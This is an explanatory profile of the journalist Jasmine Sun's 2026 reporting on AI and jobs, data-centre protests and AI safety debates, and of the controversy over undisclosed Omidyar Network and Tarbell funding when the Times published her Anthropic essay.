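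Much of the evidence is hard to check. Sources at laboratories and venture firms wanted her to publish their worries but couldn't be named because their employers restrict what they say. One told her that chief executives were already replacing staff with AI, starting with overseas contractors because dismissing them would cause less fuss. People who agree to spend an hour discussing their fears with a journalist may also be more fearful than their colleagues. Still, Sun was reporting what insiders believe, and her access to them is valuable for that purpose.

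Sun treats whether the executives are right as a separate question. She told Truex that AI researchers have mostly worked only in software, which is unusually easy to automate. There is plenty of public code to train on, nearly everything a programmer needs to know is inside the computer, and anyone can test whether a program runs. She does think the executives' warnings were sincere, because Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, toned them down as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. But a change of audience could also explain both the early alarm and the later calm, since she told Qureshi that AI companies had spent years shaping their messages to impress investors and recruits.

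Readers on Instagram gave her two main replies: that America already had an underclass and tech workers were only now noticing, and that it was time to get out the pitchforks. In *AI's permanent underclass problem*, precariatmusings was glad to see the subject go viral after warning about it for 18 months. According to Sun, Marc Andreessen called the idea crazy.

The more substantial objections were about what AI would do to work. Altman posted that he wanted to build tools that help workers, not machines that replace them. Sun answered that the same tool can do both, and that OpenAI doesn't get to decide how its customers use it. An image generator helps a senior designer try out ideas for a brand, but it also replaces the junior who used to illustrate the company blog. A fast-growing start-up may give its engineers Claude Code and keep hiring, while a declining software firm uses it to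 cut half its engineers.

David George, of Andreessen's venture firm, appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. He argued that cheaper software would increase demand for software and so create jobs. Sun accepts that this has usually happened, but says it did so only because people were still needed to meet the demand. If AI learns new tasks faster than workers can retrain, output can grow while employment falls. Her argument is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the paradox guarantees jobs, though she presents it as a possibility, not as something employment figures already show. She grants that hiring of software engineers had so far matched the optimists' predictions.

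The economist Alex Imas and the Times columnist Ezra Klein expected people to spend more on services they want a human to provide, such as care, teaching and coaching. Klein wrote that using AI had given him more to discuss with his doctor, therapist and editors. Sun, by contrast, quit therapy when her therapist doubled the rate and talked to Claude instead, and with AI tools she didn't need a video editor. She worries about an economy in which most people serve the very rich and make do with cheap digital substitutes themselves. The contrast shows how much the optimistic case depends on who can afford human services, though two people's habits can't settle the question. Klein interviewed her on his podcast in August.

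Her own forecast, given in a footnote with "soft" confidence of about 50 percent, is milder than the essay's title suggests. She expects no mass jobs apocalypse, because most jobs have some physical, social or legally protected part that is hard to automate. She does expect layoffs and hiring freezes for software engineers, customer support staff, graphic designers and copywriters, with new graduates and older workers hit hardest. She thinks people will still have jobs in five to ten years, but more of those jobs will be in care and entertainment, in tiny businesses or in gig work, and wealth will be less equal. She likes to quote Frey's remark that for a worker "the short run can be a lifetime", and she thinks even a few million lost jobs could be politically explosive.

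Sun finished the essay while travelling in China, where many young graduates were out of work for reasons that had little to do with AI. Some had become "full-time children", whose parents pay them to do housework and keep them company. Others delivered food for around $14 a day. Her 24-year-old cousin scoffed at American worries, saying that in China "there are too many people" for the jobs. People she met mostly wanted to master AI before a competitor did, and she saw as much resignation as enthusiasm in this.

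The Chinese government also seemed more willing to protect workers. Sun cites the researcher Matt Sheehan on an arbitration ruling in Beijing that a company can't lawfully fire someone just because AI can do the job. Her aunt, who works for a state-owned company, thought AI let two people do the work of three but didn't expect layoffs. Sun warmed to the idea of an American public works programme for the AI era after seeing spotless parks with more gardeners than they appeared to need. She called herself a shallow observer and noted that China's welfare system is much more limited than America's.

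### The data-centre report

In August Sun published *No data centers in my backyard*, based on a trip to towns where residents were fighting data centres, including some in Wisconsin and Michigan. She wanted to know whether most people cared or only a passionate few, and whether they were really objecting to AI. She starts with the physical drawbacks of the buildings, which are big, ugly and noisy and use a lot of electricity. But she writes that factories and solar farms have similar drawbacks and don't attract the same hatred.

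She found more of the explanation in how the companies behaved. They asked for confidentiality agreements, rushed approvals and offered huge sums, so residents felt that the decision had already been made. Few people saw a benefit worth the trouble. Permanent jobs were scarce, tax money could take years to arrive, and activists told her that help with writing emails didn't justify a data centre. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll, told her that opinion only becomes this lopsided when one side fails to make a case. Americans also had little trust in companies or government. She heard "I don't believe them" in response to whatever developers promised, whether cooling systems that recycle water, millions in taxes or a thousand jobs.

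Sun concluded that AI populism is "more about populism than about AI". She and her friends felt slightly ashamed of how they had caricatured the protesters before the trip. She had also changed her mind about what might satisfy them. In April she had followed Frey in linking attitudes to income, and in June she told Qureshi, half joking, that the public needed a big gold cheque in the post marked "Trump x OpenAI". In the Midwest she found that a bigger offer sometimes made people more suspicious, because they took it for a bribe. She now used the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's term *thymos*, the desire for recognition as a person with worth and dignity.

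This makes her grand bargain harder to design, though perhaps not hopeless, because people can more easily believe in a cheque that has arrived than in a developer's promise to a town council.

### What she thinks about AI safety

Sun often spends time with people who worry that AI could escape human control. They are friendly but cautious with her. At an off-the-record conference in Berkeley, the organisers warned attendees that journalists were present and showed her badge on the screen as an example.

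Sun told Qureshi that a 10 percent chance of killing everybody, which would put her off building a technology, is not an unusual estimate among researchers at the laboratories. Many of them justify carrying on by pointing to their competitors and to the hope that success would end disease and make everyone rich. She thinks the people who don't mind whether humans stay in control are a minority. One of them told her at a conference that his real worry was a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant humans. She reports that "doomer" has become an insult among start-up founders and investors, and that Andreessen and David Sacks have helped tie it to "woke" regulation.

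Sun's position is closer to the safety researchers' than to the founders'. She takes the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously because independent experts are worried about them too. She also supports technical alignment research. But she thinks the safety movement spent years on human extinction and neglected jobs and mental health. When she told safety people in early 2025 that she was interested in labour, one dismissed it as a short-term harm. Sun called this a blind spot on "sociopolitical alignment" and expected it to cause them trouble later. She also thought effective altruists were admirably honest but paid too little attention to how they sounded to everyone else.

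Sun is more critical of how safety advocates talk about China. She told Truex that they had treated the country as a bogeyman for years, and then within about six months many had decided that Beijing feared rogue AI and would welcome an international pause. She thinks they read too much into policy documents that were about censorship or employment. The Chinese engineers she met mostly saw safety as complying with government rules. Truex agreed that people cherry-pick Chinese sources, but Sun did not name a particular group or document, and she said she was not an expert.

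Sun is torn over whether populism helps or hurts the safety cause. She has "quite a lot" of sympathy for the populists, since ordinary people have no other say in what the companies build. But she told Qureshi that legislating on data centres' water use would waste lawmakers' effort. She encouraged people worried about AI to go into policy, because congressional staff had told her that their bosses wanted to act but were still learning what to do. She thought advocates would be more credible outside the AI labs, because she said the public correctly sees a company's policy advocates as shills.

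### Writing after the machines can write

Sun announced in April that she had become a contributing writer at The Atlantic, for which she has reported on how language models write. She expects them soon to imitate any writer's style well enough to fool the average reader, provided someone supplies the reporting. In June she explained at a Substack media event why she was still optimistic. She argued in *The independent writer's advantage in the age of AI* that AI can summarise what is already public, but it can't get a source to reveal a secret or sneak into a small party. She concluded that secrets will become more valuable as summaries lose value.

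She also predicted that live events and interviews would matter more, because readers want to know that a real person wrote the words. She thought an odd, recognisable voice was worth more now that polished prose no longer proves that anyone worked hard on it. Writing for the Times business section had felt to her like "outputting code syntax", although reporting for it had not. She also thought AI would let one person do the work of a small company. She uses it to check facts, read contracts and negotiate her speaking fees. She told Qureshi that she sometimes gives Claude a draft and asks whether each group in it would consider its treatment fair.

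Sun's year doesn't quite support the claim that writers can thrive alone, which Substack has an obvious interest in making. She could report the underclass story without a newsroom, but the Times put it in front of a national audience. She then did much of the promotion herself, keeping the following month free for conferences and podcasts, including Bankless' *AI Populism* (2026). She told Truex that she publishes less often than most full-time writers because one big hit brings about ten times as many new subscribers as a middling post. That strategy suits a writer whose big pieces succeed and who can spend 250 hours on one.

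She has also thought about what to do if AI becomes the better writer. She calls this her "AlphaGo moment", after the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. People still play Go. In Dahl's summary of their conversation, Sun says she'll keep writing because it makes her smarter and kinder, and because her work offers readers proof that a particular person was there. These are good reasons to write, but they don't explain how she would earn a living from it, as very few Go players do from the game.

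Sun also helped the technology journalist Kevin Roose research and edit his book *The A.G.I. Chronicles*, according to the Times announcement in Editor & Publisher, *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*.

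## The New York Times post and the dispute over her funding (November 2026 onward)

### A staff job in Opinion

Kathleen Kingsbury, who runs the Times's Opinion section, announced Sun's appointment in a note that Editor & Publisher reprinted. Sun was to write a weekly newsletter on AI and appear on Opinion's shows. She would also be an occasional guest on the relaunched technology podcast "Hard Fork", where she had appeared before.

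Kingsbury added that Sun would "help shape our editorials on technology and beyond". Editorials give the newspaper's own view and usually carry no byline, so some of what Sun argues for may appear as the paper's opinion. This is probably the biggest change from jasmi.news. She also has editors at the Times, whereas she had told jasmi.news readers she was grateful to work "without any external editorial oversight".

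Kingsbury recommended the April guest essay and the Klein interview. She also credited Sun with following the backlash against data centres "long before it became a story in the midterms", the congressional elections of November 2026. That's fair if Sun is being compared with other national writers. She wrote about the backlash in February, nine months before the vote, but state legislatures were already debating the issue.

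### The Anthropic essay

On 18 November, the day after the announcement, the Times published Sun's "I Spent a Year Talking to Anthropic Employees. Here's What They Believe". According to *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), she wrote about the employees' views on AI safety and asked whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission after going public.

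Anthropic priced those shares at $83 each the same day. Compton (2026) reported the price for Fox Business just after 5 p.m. Eastern time in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, and trading was due to start the next morning. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion, more than any previous initial public offering, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*.

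Ortutay's figures show why Sun's question mattered. Anthropic was unprofitable under standard accounting rules and had $6.2 billion of debt. Its leases and other deals required it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months. A company with those commitments will find it expensive to hold back a product that its staff consider unsafe. Ortutay also listed growing public hostility to AI among investors' worries, so the populism Sun had been covering since February had become a financial risk.

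### Omidyar Network's stipend and its shares

In late November the website ZeroHedge reported that Sun had taken money from an Anthropic investor and that the Times had run her essay without disclosing this to readers. The investor was eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's Omidyar Network, whose journalism residency Sun had held in the first half of 2026.

ZeroHedge put the payment at $50,000, which matches the advertised terms. Omidyar Network's job listing, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered $8,000 a month from mid-January to mid-July and $2,000 for travel. The terms could have changed, since the listing was for up to five reporters and the organisation chose nine. When Omidyar Network (2026) introduced the nine in January, it promised each a stipend and travel expenses but gave no amounts.

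If Sun received the advertised $48,000 stipend, it was a lot of money for a newsletter writer. She would have needed about 760 subscribers paying $70 a year to earn as much after Substack's cut. According to its listing, the programme aims to help freelancers make ends meet while they do deep reporting that may not pay the bills.

The shares came from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, an early Anthropic investor. Omidyar Network (2024) announced on 1 April 2024 that it had bought some of FTX's holding alongside the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Ford paid $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and Nathan Cummings $1 million. Together they paid less than 1 percent of what FTX's estate raised in the sale. Ford and Omidyar Network had also backed Reboot, though not Sun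 personally.

Omidyar Network put the number of shares at just under 50,000, while ImpactAlpha put it at just under 250,000. Both can be right if the smaller number is Omidyar Network's own holding and the larger is the total for all three buyers, since each would then have paid about $30 a share.

ZeroHedge valued Omidyar Network's stake at more than $55 million when trading opened, but 50,000 shares at the offering price of $83 would be worth only about $4 million. Anthropic has probably split its shares since 2024, which would give each holder more shares without changing the value of the stake. If the $55 million figure is right, the investment had grown more than 36-fold.

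### The Tarbell grant

ZeroHedge's second complaint concerned a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. Tarbell is linked to Anthropic less directly, through one of its main funders, Coefficient Giving. This is the philanthropy of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. 凤凰网, citing Fox News, reports that Coefficient Giving gave Tarbell a total of more than $4.7 million. That figure is for the whole organisation, not Sun's grant.

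Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre had not funded the Times essay. It had paid for Sun's August report on data centres, and she had disclosed the grant in that piece. His reply answers most of the complaint. A strict editor might still have wanted the essay to mention such a recent grant, even though it was for work on a different subject.

The dispute also drew in Transformer, an AI newsletter that Tarbell publishes. On 9 November its editor called on Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. Huang resigned three days later, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November. These events may be relevant to Tarbell's influence, but they have no bearing on how Sun wrote about Anthropic.

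### Whether readers should have known

Sun's residency was public. Omidyar Network named her in January, and by June she was thanking the programme on her newsletter's about page. In August, Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* listed her as a past resident. The organisation had announced its purchase of Anthropic shares two years earlier. But a reader would have had to piece these facts together from separate pages, because Sun's about page named Omidyar Network without mentioning the shares. According to 凤凰网, the Times essay disclosed neither the residency nor the shares.

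It should have disclosed the residency. The stipend ended four months before the essay appeared, but Sun had been talking to Anthropic employees for a year, so some of those conversations probably took place while Omidyar Network was paying her. The essay's subject was also close to that of the residency. Omidyar Network had announced in January that she would examine "the communities, values, and subcultures that drive the AI industry".

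A disclosure would have taken one sentence. ImpactAlpha included one in its article about the share purchase, noting in brackets that Omidyar Network and Ford had sponsored some of its projects and that Ford was an investor in it. Sun had made a similar disclosure about Tarbell in August. It isn't clear whether she told her editors at the Times about the residency, but they could easily have found out, since Kingsbury's announcement mentioned the newsletter that thanked Omidyar Network. ZeroHedge's report included no response from the Times.

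### Whether the money affected the essay

No direct evidence has emerged that any funder interfered with the text. Responding to the criticism, Omidyar Network said its residents have full editorial control, as the original listing had promised. The listing did ask residents to publish about one piece a month and check in with staff roughly twice a month, which gives the funder regular contact but no power over a draft.

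Omidyar Network had more influence over whom it paid. Its listing gave priority to reporters covering subjects such as market concentration, workers' power and the regulation of technology. Others in Sun's group planned to investigate how technology companies lobby governments and how AI development harms vulnerable people. An investor who wanted flattering coverage of the AI industry would be unlikely to make these choices. Sun's own April essay, published during the residency, wasn't flattering either.

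Still, a funder can be critical of the industry and favor Anthropic. Omidyar Network said its purchase supported "the safe and responsible development of generative AI". According to 凤凰网, it also says it helps Anthropic live up to its social commitments. It therefore had an interest in Anthropic's reputation for safety, which Sun was writing about, as well as in the company's share price.

Sun had less to gain, because the advertised stipend was a fixed sum that didn't depend on the value of Anthropic's shares. The residency is open only to working freelancers, so joining the Times made her ineligible for a second one. She might still have felt grateful to her funder, which is a reason to tell readers about the money even if nobody asked her to change a word.

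Some later criticism went further than the facts. On 30 November, *NYTimes* (Strom, 2026), a post on the conservative site HotAir, accused the newspaper of hiding "Anthropic funding behind new AI opinion writer". The residency money came from Omidyar Network, an Anthropic shareholder, not from Anthropic. Omidyar Network had paid $1.5 million for its shares, but that money went to FTX's bankruptcy estate rather than to Anthropic.
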